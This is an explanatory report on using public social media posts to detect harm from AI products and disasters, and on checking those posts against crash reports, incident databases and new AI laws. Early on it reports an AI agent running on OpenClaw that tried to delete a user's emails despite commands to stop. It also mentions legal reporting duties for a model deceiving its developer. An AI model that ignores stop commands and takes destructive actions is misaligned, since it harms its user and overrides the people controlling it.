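# Public social media posts as an early sensor of harm from AI products: matching posts to systems and checking them against official records

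## What it means to use public posts as a sensor, and what counts as an official record

A public-post sensor is a procedure that collects public social media posts and uses them to estimate what happened, when, how severe it was and which system was involved. Disaster researchers have used such procedures to work out which road, power line or district a storm had hit, and have then compared their estimates with official damage records. People also post when an AI product goes wrong, such as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a driverless car blocks an ambulance. Whether those posts can be used to detect harm from AI products depends largely on how reliably a researcher can match a post to a particular product and whether any independent record exists to check it against.

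In one such post, from February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, said an AI agent had tried to delete her emails despite commands to stop. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on a user's accounts. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the episode as Incident 1542, one of 148 entries that *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers.

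Anyone who wants to use this post as evidence has to establish whether the incident happened, which system caused it, how bad it was, and who can confirm it. Yue is a named professional with a reputation to lose, which makes the post more credible, but most people who post about AI products are strangers. OpenClaw hands its work to a language model that the user picks, so the name "OpenClaw" doesn't identify whose model issued the deletions. The damage depends greatly on whether the agent emptied the mailbox or only tried to. Someone with access to the logs on Yue's computer could probably confirm what happened, and the company that served the model might be able to as well, but no regulator keeps records of deleted emails.

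The second question is attribution, which means tying a reported harm to a specific product, version and responsible company. The third affects whether the event counts as an AI incident. Here, an AI incident is an event in which a deployed AI system caused or contributed to harm, so a fear, a prediction or a test result does not qualify. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared other definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that they differ on what qualifies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires actual harm to people, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm". If Yue stopped the agent before any mail disappeared, her case qualifies for the database but not under the OECD's definition. There is also no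 agreed rule for whether a failure that recurs across many users counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem.

Public posts may reveal faults that companies' own monitoring misses. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors caught the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%. The gap is probably partly because 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from ones built for other kinds of software. But monitors that track error rates and response times will also tend to miss fluent wrong answers, and Chen and colleagues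 note that users often report faults of this kind.

The 38.3% is a reason to look for signals outside automated monitoring, but it does not measure how many of those signals reach social media. "People" includes Microsoft's own engineers, and a support ticket is not a public post. Most of the severe incidents were slowdowns and failed deployments, bad model output accounted for 14.5%, and many of these severe incidents may have harmed nobody.

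### From a count of posts to a rate of harm

The basic relation between posts and incidents is short:

**expected posts = exposure × incidents per use × chance of posting + false posts**

Exposure is how much people use a system, measured in miles, users or requests. The chance of posting, or reporting propensity, is the probability that someone who experiences an incident posts about it. False posts describe events that did not happen or that another system caused. The first three terms come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which points out that raw counts from any source mix them together.

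Underreporting and false posts can make the number of posts a poor measure of the number of incidents. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a week, one in 100,000 produces an incident, and 2% of the people affected post about it. That would mean 100 incidents a week but only two genuine posts. Three false posts would bring the expected number of posts to five.

The next week there are ten posts. If three are still false, true posts rose from two to seven. Use could have grown to 35 million conversations, or the product could have become three and a half times as dangerous per conversation. Or 7% of affected people could have posted instead of 2%, perhaps because a newspaper story made them realise that their experience was worth mentioning. It may also be that nothing changed for users and false posts rose from three to eight.

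A rise in posts could also be luck. If posts arrive independently at an average of five a week, about 3% of weeks will have ten or more. Someone who treats ten posts as an alarm will get a false one once or twice a year when watching one product, and at least one in roughly four weeks out of five when watching fifty such products.

Only one of these explanations involves a more dangerous product. Growth in use also means that more people come to harm in total, even though each conversation is as safe as before. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate exposure and harm per exposure separately. They label a problem "mitigating" when exposure grows and harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" when both grow. Post counts could rise in either case.

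To get from posts back to incidents, one has to run the relation in reverse:

**incidents per use = (posts − false posts) ÷ (exposure × chance of posting)**

The number of posts is itself an estimate, because a search or classifier misses some relevant posts and includes some irrelevant ones. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant posts that are flagged. If a search flags 200 posts with 75% precision, 150 of them are relevant. If its recall is 50%, there were about 300 relevant posts in total. Both formulas also assume at most one post per incident, so they apply only after deduplication, which merges posts about the same event so that a thousand accounts retelling Yue's story count as one incident.

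Exposure and reporting propensity are the hard quantities to estimate. Companies rarely publish usage by product and version, and Mengesha and colleagues say that for most kinds of harm, exposure has to be estimated by combining partial sources such as surveys and census data. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude. Reporting propensity is arguably harder to estimate than exposure, because measuring it requires a separate way to find people who had an incident and didn't report it.

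Comparing two periods and looking only at the change partly solves this problem. If the same unknown share of people, say 2%, post in both months, that share cancels out. This works as long as the share stays the same, which is least likely when a product has just failed in public. Coverage of one bad failure prompts other users to report theirs, but it also prompts jokers and imitators to post.

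### The records available for checking

An official record is a report kept by a regulator, public body or court, or a company's formal account of its own fault. The table shows what existed in December 2026, plus one law about to take effect. The federal crash-reporting deadlines come from *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. California's current deadlines come from *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Sidhu and colleagues give the EU and SB 53 deadlines, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives New York's.

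| Record | What it covers | Deadline | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal crash reports | Crashes with an automated driving or driver-assistance system engaged in the 30 seconds before impact | 5 days after the company learns of a serious crash; monthly for lesser crashes of automated vehicles | Yes, with redactions |
| California DMV collision reports | Collisions of autonomous vehicles in testing or deployment | 5 days or monthly since 28 April 2026; previously 10 days | Yes, at least those filed under the earlier rule |
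| EU AI Act serious-incident reports | Death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No duty to publish |
| California SB 53 reports | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from catastrophic risks; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No duty to publish |
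| New York RAISE Act reports, from 1 January 2027 | Same definition as SB 53 | 72 hours | No duty to publish |
| Vehicle complaints to NHTSA | Whatever an owner or witness chooses to report | None | Yes, without personal details |
| Court filings | Allegations, evidence and rulings | Set by the case | Mostly, unless sealed |
| Company status pages and postmortems | Outages and faults that the company chooses to explain | Usually none | Yes |

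The deadlines affect lead time, which is how long before the official record the posts gave a usable signal. When a report is due within five days, a post can precede it by only a few days. A post can precede the public version by longer, because NHTSA updates its public files monthly.

Those federal files are the most detailed. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, each record lists the reporting company and the vehicle's make, model and year, describes the road and the object struck, and usually includes a narrative. An identifier links multiple reports of the same crash. However, redactions make the records harder to match to posts. The public version gives the month of the crash but not the day, and a company can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version and the narrative as confidential. A post saying that a robotaxi hit a parked van on Tuesday may fit several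 records equally well.

An official crash report may not be independent of the post it seems to corroborate. The five-day reporting period starts when a company has "notice" of a crash, which NHTSA defines to include media reports and customer complaints, even if the company hasn't verified them. A widely shared video could therefore prompt the official report. The report is still useful because the company must state whether the automated system was engaged, and may have vehicle data to support its answer. The form also has a field for the source of the notice, so a researcher can exclude reports that began with the press.

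A missing record does not prove that no crash happened. Automated vehicles generally transmit detailed data to their operators, but many cars with driver assistance do not, and NHTSA warns that their manufacturers may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. The order also does not require companies to report mileage. In May 2026, NHTSA declined requests to add it, saying that the order is an early-warning mechanism and was not designed for comparing companies. Researchers therefore cannot calculate incident rates per mile from the federal files alone.

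California's records fill some of these gaps. The California DMV (2026) lists each collision report by company and exact date, and had received 915 reports by 9 January 2026. The reports combine form fields, checkboxes and free text, which makes them slow to analyse in bulk. Alam, Zhang and colleagues used a ChatGPT model to extract the data from 970 reports for *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots*. Since April 2026, the rules have also required companies to report miles travelled and any occasions when a driverless vehicle became immobilized. The California DMV memo covers how companies file these reports, but not how much of the new data will be public.

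Official records are much worse outside road vehicles. The European Commission's draft template for serious incidents has fields for the product's EU database number, its software version and the dates the incident began, ended and came to light, which would settle attribution in most cases. But the reports go to national authorities or the EU AI Office, and Mengesha and colleagues found no mandate to pool or publish them. The Commission also proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on these reports would need to check that the duty to report already binds the provider. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to a few frontier developers and to extreme events. Yue's emails would almost certainly not trigger a report under any of the three laws.

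The remaining sources are complaints, court files and the companies themselves. NHTSA uses vehicle owners' complaints in deciding what to investigate, but a complaint, like a post, is still one person's account. Court files vary a great deal in what they establish. The wrongful-death suits against chatbot companies contain allegations, which a judge may or may not accept. *Mata v. Avianca*, a reference case in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026), ended with a US federal court ruling that penalised two lawyers and their firm for a brief citing non-existent cases generated by ChatGPT. That ruling provides answers to all four questions, including the name of the product. Companies' status pages, which log outages, and postmortems, which explain in writing what went wrong, can be equally specific, but the company decides which faults to write up.

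### Why the incident databases are not official records

Two collections could be mistaken for the missing official record on chatbots and agents. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and has human editors. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically gathers news articles and uses AI to summarise and label them. It held about 16,000 entries in July 2026, but the OECD asks readers not to treat the contents as its official view. The entries also include "hazards", where nothing has yet gone wrong, such as a fundraising round by the German defence company Helsing.

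Both draw mainly on news. When Popchanovska and colleagues assembled 9,705 entries from these two collections and a third, the AIAAIC repository, they used a single media article to represent each entry. Checking a post against these collections therefore mostly means checking whether a journalist wrote about it, and the post may have been the journalist's only source. An entry for Yue's case shows that the story spread, but doesn't independently confirm what happened.

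The counts are no more reliable than the individual entries. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English. Editors' interests also shape these databases. Atherton explains that a cluster of entries from Kosovo in mid-2026 arose partly because he had decided to search the local press and work backwards, and he warns against reading such clusters as frequencies. Delays distort the counts further. The February episode with Yue's emails did not receive its number until sometime between May and July.

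Mengesha and colleagues ran into the counting problem when they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harms behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people, and three reported safety tests, which are not incidents in the sense used here. Nearly all of the increase must therefore come from the other three, which each combine many cases. One of these is based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. Their method uses such a count only as a lower bound on the true number of harms, and the estimate has to come from other sources.

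## Hurricane Harvey: matching tweets to five Houston highways

Drivers, like users of AI products, seldom write out official names. Someone on Interstate 45 in Houston may call it "I-45", "45" or "the Gulf Freeway". For *Assessing Disaster Impacts on Highways Using Social Media*, Chen, Wang and Ji (2019) had to sort out such names to estimate how badly Hurricane Harvey had hit five of the city's highways, including I-10, I-45 and the Sam Houston Tollway. Harvey made landfall in Texas on 25 August 2017 and took nearly five days to move east of the Houston region, according to Click2Houston's *Report gives new insight into just how bad Hurricane Harvey really was*.

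The study uses 53,567 tweets from 23 August to 5 September. It divides this period into a three-day pre-peak phase, a five-day peak and a six-day post-peak phase. For each highway, the researchers counted the matching tweets in each phase and looked at what they were about.

All of the tweets were geotagged, meaning they carried coordinates. Few tweets are, because Twitter leaves precise location off by default. Tsou, Zhang and Jung (2017) put the share at around 1% in *Identifying Data Noises, User Biases, and System Errors in Geo-tagged Twitter Messages*, and *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023), which covers all tweets from a 24-hour period, gives 0.5%. If the share in Houston was 1%, people there posted about 5.4 million tweets in those two weeks, and the study covers only a small and probably unrepresentative part of them.

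### Deciding which highway a tweet is about

The researchers began with a lexicon, a list of the names, nicknames and abbreviations for each road. Direct terms, such as "i-45", identify a highway on their own. Indirect terms, such as "45" or "45 gulf", may refer to the highway but can easily mean something else, so they count only when a confirming word stands next to them. For a single highway, the logic is:

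1. Search the tweet for a direct term. If there is one, assign the tweet to the highway.
2. If there isn't, search for an indirect term. If there is none, the tweet does not count for this highway.
3. If there is an indirect term, look at the neighbouring words. Assign the tweet only if one of them is a highway word, such as "freeway".

Chen, Wang and Ji illustrate the problem with a tweet that mentions "45 songs". A plain search for "45" would count it as a tweet about I-45. The neighbour rule rejects it because "songs" is not a highway word.

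This rule matters because relevant tweets are rare. I-10 had 395 matches in two weeks, or 0.7% of the sample. If 1% of tweets in the sample contained the number 45 for some unrelated reason, a plain search would return more than 500 false matches for I-45, more than I-10's total. Khatri (2015), in *Real-time Road Traffic Information Detection Through Social Media*, makes the same point about an earlier system for detecting car crashes, which wrongly flagged 13% of unrelated tweets. Because well under 1% of tweets concern traffic, most of the tweets it flagged would have been false matches.

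The neighbour rule lowers recall. It drops a very useful tweet like "45 is under water" because there is no highway word next to the number. It also lets through some false matches, such as "45 freeway closures this morning", where 45 is the number of closures. These errors could become more common during a flood, when people have more closures to count, and would then look like a rise in posts about I-45.

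The study gives no precision or recall for the rule. The nearest available test of keyword matching is in *A Multi-label Classification Approach to Identify Hurricane-induced Infrastructure Disruptions Using Social Media* (Roy, Hasan and Mozumder, 2020). Five people labeled tweets from two other hurricanes, Irma and Michael, and the paper compared a keyword search with classifiers trained on some of the Irma tweets. On the remaining Irma tweets, the keyword search scored 0.55 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best classifier scored 0.72. On the Michael tweets, which were not used in training, the keyword search scored 0.656 and the classifier scored 0.658.

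Training helped a great deal with the storm that supplied the training data, but hardly at all with the next one. This is encouraging for a simple lexicon, which needs no labelled examples. However, Roy and colleagues sorted tweets by type of disruption, such as power or transport, and did not test whether keywords could tell one highway from another.

Language models are a newer option. Abdul Wahab and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring CIFs During Disasters Using LLMs*, apply them to posts about critical infrastructure facilities (CIFs), partly because labelling training data takes so much work. An earlier project had labelled around 77,000 tweets by hand to train its classifiers. A language model could presumably keep "45 is under water" and reject "45 freeway closures", but someone would still have to measure how often it classified such posts correctly.

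### From matched tweets to intensity

Intensity is the volume of posts about a highway divided by the volume in a normal period, here the pre-peak phase. The daily rates and intensities below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Phase | Days | I-10 tweets | I-10 tweets per day | I-10 intensity | I-45 intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-peak | 3 | 38 | 12.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Peak | 5 | 171 | 34.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
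| Post-peak | 6 | 186 | 31.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Tweets matched to I-10 fell slightly after the peak, from 34.2 to 31 per day. The raw count rose only because the last phase was a day longer.

Dividing by a baseline also makes roads comparable. A busy highway through crowded districts will attract more tweets than a quiet one in any week. Population can distort maps of disaster tweets in the same way. *Disaster Impacts Surveillance from Social Media with Topic Modeling and Feature Extraction* (Mihunov, Jafari and colleagues, 2022) found that tweets about Harvey's impacts tracked population density but not flood depth or damage. Comparing each road's tweet volume with its own earlier volume removes such differences if they stay constant.

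The most interesting result is the contrast between I-10 and I-45. Both drew more tweets at the peak. Afterwards, tweets about I-10 stayed at 2.4 times their baseline while those about I-45 dropped to half of theirs, which suggests that I-45 recovered much sooner. A list of closures for a Tuesday after the storm, published by Houston Press, gives this some support. The list came from Houston TranStar, the region's traffic management centre. The main lanes of both highways were apparently open by then, but I-10 had impassable exits at Monmouth and, in both directions, at Eldridge, while I-45 had one, at Memorial.

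I-45's intensity of 0.5 probably means that fewer people were driving on it. It can't mean that the road was in better condition than before the hurricane. The post-peak phase, from Thursday 31 August to Tuesday 5 September, included a weekend and Labor Day, whereas the three baseline days were all working days. With fewer commuters, there would be fewer accidents and delays to post about. The method doesn't measure traffic, so it can't distinguish a drop in posts caused by road repairs from one caused by lighter traffic.

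The baseline is also flawed because it includes the day of landfall. People were already preparing for the storm, and some may have been leaving. If this raised the number of highway tweets above an ordinary week's level, the intensities in the table are too low. A few weeks from earlier in the summer would have been a better baseline and also shown how much the volume normally varies between working days and weekends.

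The counts are also small enough for chance to matter. If tweets arrived independently, the 95% range for I-10's peak intensity would be about 1.9 to 3.8. The increase over the baseline is clear, but the difference between 2.7 and 2.4 could easily be due to chance. The true ranges are wider because one closure can prompt a dozen tweets.

### Checking the matches by location and topic

The procedure matches tweets using only their text, so their coordinates can serve as a check. If the lexicon were mostly catching tweets like the one about 45 songs, the matches for I-45 would be scattered across Houston. Chen, Wang and Ji found that tweets lay on or near their matched highway. This is good evidence that the procedure usually picks the right road, and the check doesn't require anyone to read and label the tweets.

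The map can't measure recall because it doesn't show tweets that the procedure missed. It is also less informative near downtown, where I-10 and I-45 run close together and a point may be near both. A correct match can look wrong if a driver posts about the highway after getting home.

A tweet with coordinates near a highway may not have come from someone on it. Tsou and colleagues examined a month of geotagged tweets and classed 29% of those from San Diego County and 53% of those from the city of Columbus, Ohio, as noise from automated or partly automated commercial accounts. Most were job advertisements, but some came from an automated traffic service. In Columbus, that service's tweets clustered closely along major roads and intersections, so they would nearly always pass the location check.

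Posts from traffic accounts could also make up a large part of the Harvey matches. The traffic service produced 0.5% of geotagged tweets in San Diego and 2.8% in Columbus. The same shares of the Houston sample would be about 290 and 1,500 tweets, compared with 395 matches for I-10. Khatri counted around ten professional accounts devoted to Houston traffic. *Automatic Query Optimization for Retrieving Traffic Tweets* (2020) reports that, of 5,000 traffic tweets collected from around Louisville, Kentucky, the vast majority of the relevant ones came from government and news sources. Private individuals posted far less often and less precisely.

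If professional accounts run by a few organisations posted many of the tweets, intensity would partly measure how often those organisations posted, and the sensor would be less "public" than it appears. The tweets could still be accurate, since a professional account is probably more accurate about a closed lane than a passing driver is.

The topics of the tweets provide another check. Before the peak, typical words were "accident" and "delay". "Flood" and "close" then replaced them. A rise in volume alone could come from a bad week of ordinary collisions, but the change in vocabulary makes the flood a much more likely cause.

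A word like "flood" in a tweet doesn't establish that the road was under water. Roy and colleagues found many tweets that mentioned a disruption without saying that one had happened. Some people felt lucky to still have power, and one was watching as much Netflix as possible in case it went out. A tweet saying that I-10 had not flooded would also increase I-10's intensity and its count of "flood".

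### Testing the results against closure lists and a flood report

Chen, Wang and Ji checked their findings against newspaper lists of road closures and an official report on the storm, and the findings matched both. This match is strong evidence only if wrong findings would probably have conflicted with those sources.

Tweets and official records were unlikely to disagree at the peak of the flooding. On 27 August, Community Impact's *Nearly 200 high water spots reported Houston area roadways Sunday morning* (2017) listed flooding that had closed all eastbound main lanes of I-10 at one location and all northbound main lanes of I-45 at another. The county had more than 200 high-water locations. Someone who guessed that every major highway had flooded, without reading any tweets, would also have done well.

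Recovery is a harder test because the roads recovered at different rates. KTRK's *West Beltway remains underwater after Harvey* (2017) reported that part of the Sam Houston Tollway was still under water on 4 September, and that the toll authority expected to wait at least 10 days before it could assess the damage. A method that can distinguish a road in that state from one that has reopened is useful to a repair crew. But five roads allow very few such comparisons, so general agreement doesn't show how many errors the method would make on fifty.

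The tweets and the closure lists used to check them may also share sources. Local outlets took closures from Houston TranStar, as in Click2Houston's *High water locations in Houston area* (2017), and professional traffic accounts may well have used the same information. The tweets and the newspaper lists would then agree because both repeated TranStar. The Houston Chronicle, whose closure page was one of the validation sources, also posted a map of flooded streets that the public helped build, according to beSpacific's *These are the roads that are closed in Houston*. If any of the closure page came from that map, that part of the comparison would be between two sets of public reports.

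The flood report is more independent of Twitter, but it is mainly about rain and water levels. It can confirm when and where the flooding was worst, but not that a particular highway was closed. The county flood control district issued the first version, Lindner's *Immediate Report* (2017), on 5 September, the last day of the study period, and the final version the following June. Tweets therefore preceded the official account of the flood by days or months, but they had little or no lead over the closure lists, which outlets published while the water was still rising.

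The researchers could have calculated an error rate. TranStar's closures could have shown whether each of the five highways was open or closed on each of the 14 days, giving 70 highway-days to check. The researchers could then have set a threshold, say twice the baseline, and counted how often the number of tweets exceeded it on days with a closure and on days without. They could also have estimated the matching rule's precision and recall by reading a few hundred tweets.

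Even then, some disagreements could have come from gaps in the official record. Another study of Harvey, *Lessons from Harvey* (2021), used calls for help on Twitter to estimate which properties in Harris County had flood damage. Between 36% and 53% of the damage estimates from Twitter did not appear in the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) estimates. Some of these may have been false alarms, but the researchers treat them as a useful addition to an incomplete official record.

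## Measuring severity and place from posts in other disasters

The Harvey study compared each of five highways, chosen in advance, with its own past. Finding out which of several hundred towns a disaster has damaged most requires a measure that can be compared across towns, and a way to check it against the actual damage.

Kryvasheyeu and colleagues (2016) studied Twitter activity in 50 US metropolitan areas before, during and after Hurricane Sandy, which struck the East Coast in October 2012. Activity related to the hurricane was higher closer to Sandy's path, and Twitter activity per head correlated strongly with economic damage per head. Using per-head figures stops city size from producing the correlation by itself.

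The correlation is still weaker evidence than it seems that tweets can map damage. The researchers found that Twitter activity reflected perceived threats as well as real ones, so people in a city that prepares for a hurricane and escapes it may post a lot. Distance from the hurricane's path could also explain much of the correlation, because people near the path get more wind and have more reason to post about it. A map of distances might therefore predict damage about as well as the tweets do. A harder test would compare places equally far from the path. People in some of the worst-hit places may also post little because they have lost power and phone service.

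Dividing by population can also overcorrect. Arthur, Boulton and colleagues (2017), in *Social Sensing of Floods in the UK*, mapped tweets about current floods onto a grid covering England and Wales. Without any correction, London almost always looked flooded. They therefore scaled each square's score as follows:

**adjusted score = tweets in the square ÷ (population of the square)^α**

When α is 0 there is no correction, and when it is 1 the score is tweets per head. The researchers tested different values against official flood records, and their best settings had α between 0.15 and 0.4. At 0.4, a square with 100 times the population of another needs about six times as many tweets to get the same score, while at 1 it would need 100 times as many. A partial correction may work best because a flood often affects a single street or stretch of road, so the number of witnesses doesn't grow in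 proportion to the square's population.

### Working out which place a post is about

Arthur and colleagues kept 122,281 tweets as probably describing current UK floods. Only 1,574 of them (1.3%) had a geotag, but 65% contained some information about location, mostly place names in the message or the user's profile. Geoparsing, which turns such names into coordinates, gave the researchers about 50 times as many tweets to work with.

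Their procedure uses the geotag if there is one. Otherwise it looks up each place name in a geographical database, which returns a point or an outline and a score for how good the match is. It then picks the area where the best-scoring outlines overlap. For example, a user whose profile gives "Cumbria / London" might tweet about flooding in Carlisle. Carlisle lies inside Cumbria, so the procedure places the tweet in Carlisle and ignores London. If it can only narrow the location to Wales, it divides the tweet's weight among all the map squares in Wales.

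A post about a disaster can name places other than the one that was damaged. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (Hameed, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post about deaths in Mati, a Greek coastal town that burned in a wildfire. The post also had hashtags for Athens and Greece, so a plain search for place names would return all three. The researchers trained language models to extract only the places that had suffered an impact. The best model had an F1 score of 0.74 on this task and 0.69 on identifying the impact itself. That may be good enough to rank regions, but rescuers sent to every extracted location would make many wasted trips.

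Li (2026), in *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens*, recommends working at the level of cities or counties because locations as precise as a neighbourhood are hard to validate. The availability of location data also varies by platform. Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *DisImpact*, found location metadata on 38% of the TikTok posts they analysed about the 2024 hurricanes, 14% of the YouTube posts and none of the Reddit posts. Geoparsing, the only option for Reddit, found a place for just 19% of the posts there.

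### Grading damage instead of counting posts

In July 2019, a series of earthquakes near Ridgecrest, California, caused light to moderate shaking across a region of about 15 million people. Ruan, Kong and Zhang collected 510,579 tweets about the earthquakes for *An analysis of Twitter responses to the 2019 Ridgecrest Earthquake sequence*. Many of the people tweeting had presumably felt the shaking but had no losses, so the number of tweets would be a poor measure of damage.

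The Ridgecrest study that Li describes graded the content of tweets instead. The researchers selected tweets that mentioned damage, then labelled a sample by hand as showing no, slight, moderate or severe damage. They based these levels on the Modified Mercalli scale, which grades an earthquake by what people feel and what breaks. After testing several classifiers on the labelled tweets, they used geotags and geoparsing to assign damage levels to counties.

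The tweet-based map broadly agreed with the US Geological Survey's "Did You Feel It?" map, which draws on an online questionnaire about shaking and its effects. Estimated damage was highest in Kern and Inyo, the counties near the epicentre, and much lower farther away. The tweet-based estimate rose quickly after the main shocks and generally settled within about 12 to 14 hours.

The estimate "settled" when new tweets stopped changing it, which does not mean it was correct. The tweets were available far sooner than building inspections, but they had no obvious lead over the questionnaire, which people can fill in as soon as the shaking stops. A thesis on the same earthquakes, *Social media crowdsourcing for rapid damage assessment following sudden-onset earthquakes*, also tests a text classifier on five other earthquakes and reports that accuracy remains a challenge compared with instruments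 and inspections.

The questionnaire is only a partly independent check, because it also relies on people who choose to respond. If people with cracked walls are more likely than their neighbours both to tweet and to fill in the questionnaire, both maps will exaggerate the damage. The questionnaire can still help detect when a classifier misreads tweets or puts them in the wrong county.

More recent models don't reliably improve the match. In *A Multimodal, Multilingual, and Multidimensional Pipeline for Fine-grained Crowdsourcing Earthquake Damage Evaluation*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) had three models grade tweets and their pictures on a ten-level version of the Mercalli scale. They compared the average grade for each city with the "Did You Feel It?" result. For Ridgecrest, all three correlations were positive, and the highest was 0.78. For a 2021 earthquake off Fukushima, Japan, where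 most tweets were in Japanese, two models reached 0.47, and the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a correlation of only 0.04.

Ma and colleagues had picked Gemini as the best performer for Ridgecrest when they studied how damage fell with distance. Someone who chose a model based on the California results could therefore have got almost useless estimates in Japan, and wouldn't have known until the questionnaire results were in.

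The wording of the prompt also affected the grades. When the researchers rephrased it seven ways for 50 tweets, the grades for each tweet typically had a standard deviation of one to two levels. They consider this reasonably stable, and it probably is for a city with hundreds of tweets, where such errors partly cancel out. But in a town with three tweets, it could change the grade from slight to moderate damage. Adding pictures to the text improved the models' grades. Grades based on pictures alone were worse, especially for Fukushima, where many of the pictures were selfies, emojis or screenshots.

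### DisImpact and the risk of weighting by engagement

*Social media for managing disasters triggered by natural hazards* (Gopal, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 250 disaster studies from 2010 to 2023 and found that Twitter was their main source of data. Free academic access to Twitter ended in 2023. Yao and colleagues could not afford paid access, so for DisImpact they collected 134,053 posts from Reddit, TikTok and YouTube about the 2024 Atlantic hurricanes and the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. A language model discarded more than a third of the posts as irrelevant, including some about the Miami Hurricanes football team.

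The same model then assigned each remaining post to one of ten categories, or to "other". Five categories are physical: casualties, evacuations, infrastructure damage, environmental damage and resource shortages. The other five are social: public health, psychological distress, bias narratives (including political blame), assistance and recovery, and socioeconomic disruption. The model matched the human consensus on 91% of sampled hurricane posts and 88% of sampled wildfire posts, so the sorting seems to be the reliable part of the method.

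The researchers then calculated a weekly index for each category:

**index = share × weight**

**share = (posts in the category + 0.5) ÷ (posts in all categories + 0.5 × number of categories)**

**weight = arctan((posts this week − average posts per week) ÷ interquartile range) + π/2**

The added 0.5 stops rare categories from dropping to zero. The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the weekly totals. The weight is close to 0 in a very quiet week, 1.57 in an average one and close to 3.14 in a very busy one. Yao and colleagues describe the weight as a measure of public engagement, but it uses only the number of posts, not likes, shares or comments.

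Suppose an average week has 1,000 posts, the interquartile range is also 1,000, and 100 posts concern casualties, which gives a casualty index of 0.16. The next week a video goes viral and the total doubles to 2,000. If casualty posts also double, the casualty index rises by 50%. If they stay at 100 and all the extra posts are about politics, it falls by 25%. The index can change in both cases without anyone having been hurt or rescued.

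Weighting posts by engagement is risky because engagement measures attention, which can rise or fall without any change in harm. Yao and colleagues found that after the disasters, states outside the affected area often scored higher on the social index than on the physical one, probably because people there were discussing aid and recovery. The social index is therefore useful for studying public debate, but people who suffered no damage can raise it. Weighting by likes and shares would probably make this problem worse, since one popular post could count for more than a hundred first-hand reports that few people saw.

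The arctangent limits the effect of a viral week, but it also hides differences between very bad weeks. A week 20 interquartile ranges above average gets a weight less than 2% higher than a week 10 ranges above. The average and interquartile range are calculated from the whole collection period, so nobody could have calculated this exact index while the disaster was happening.

Yao and colleagues compared the social index for the hurricanes with FEMA's Public Assistance funding, and the physical index for the wildfires with the power of the fires as NASA satellites measured it. They shifted one series against the other by up to three weeks and calculated a rank correlation each time:

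| Lag in weeks | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes: social index and FEMA funding | 0.44 | 0.21 | −0.01 | −0.31 | −0.53 | −0.55 | −0.47 |
| Wildfires: physical index and NASA fire data | 0.11 | −0.23 | −0.29 | 0.42 | −0.55 | 0.53 | −0.33 |

They conclude from the 0.44 that posts preceded FEMA's funding by about three weeks, but their description of the lags contradicts itself. They say a negative lag means that posts lead, but they also say they paired the index in week *t* with the official figure in week *t* + lag. With that pairing, a lag of −3 matches posts to funding from three weeks earlier. The posts would then have followed the funding, which is quite plausible for an index that includes posts about government aid.

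Either way, the sample is too small to support much. The hurricane posts cover about 13 weeks. With 13 pairs of values, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the seven does. The paper cites the Sandy study for a convention that correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 are meaningful in this field, but correlations of that size aren't significant with so few weeks of data.

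The wildfire results are no more convincing. Yao and colleagues emphasise the correlation of 0.42 at lag 0 as evidence that the index tracks fires in real time. But the correlation at +2 weeks is higher, and the one at +1 week is about as strong but negative. It is hard to see why the relationship would reverse at one week and then reverse back at two. These swings look more like noise, or the effect of one or two unusual weeks.

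### Monitoring single buildings and extracting causes

*Monitoring Critical Infrastructure Facilities During Disasters Using Large Language Models* (Ziaullah, Ofli and Imran, 2024) describes how researchers tried to assess the condition of individual facilities, such as hospitals, which county averages don't show. They took the names of 58 facilities in Christchurch, New Zealand, and 82 in Broward County, Florida, from OpenStreetMap. For each facility, their system retrieved the tweets that seemed most relevant and asked a language model about the type of damage, its severity and whether the facility was open.

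The results were poor. Only about 3% of the retrieved tweets were relevant to the facility. When the model had to combine several tweets into an overall status, such as "open" or "partially closed", its F1 score was about 0.2 for both places. The researchers used Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, which are small and very old by the standards of 2026, so a current model would probably do better.

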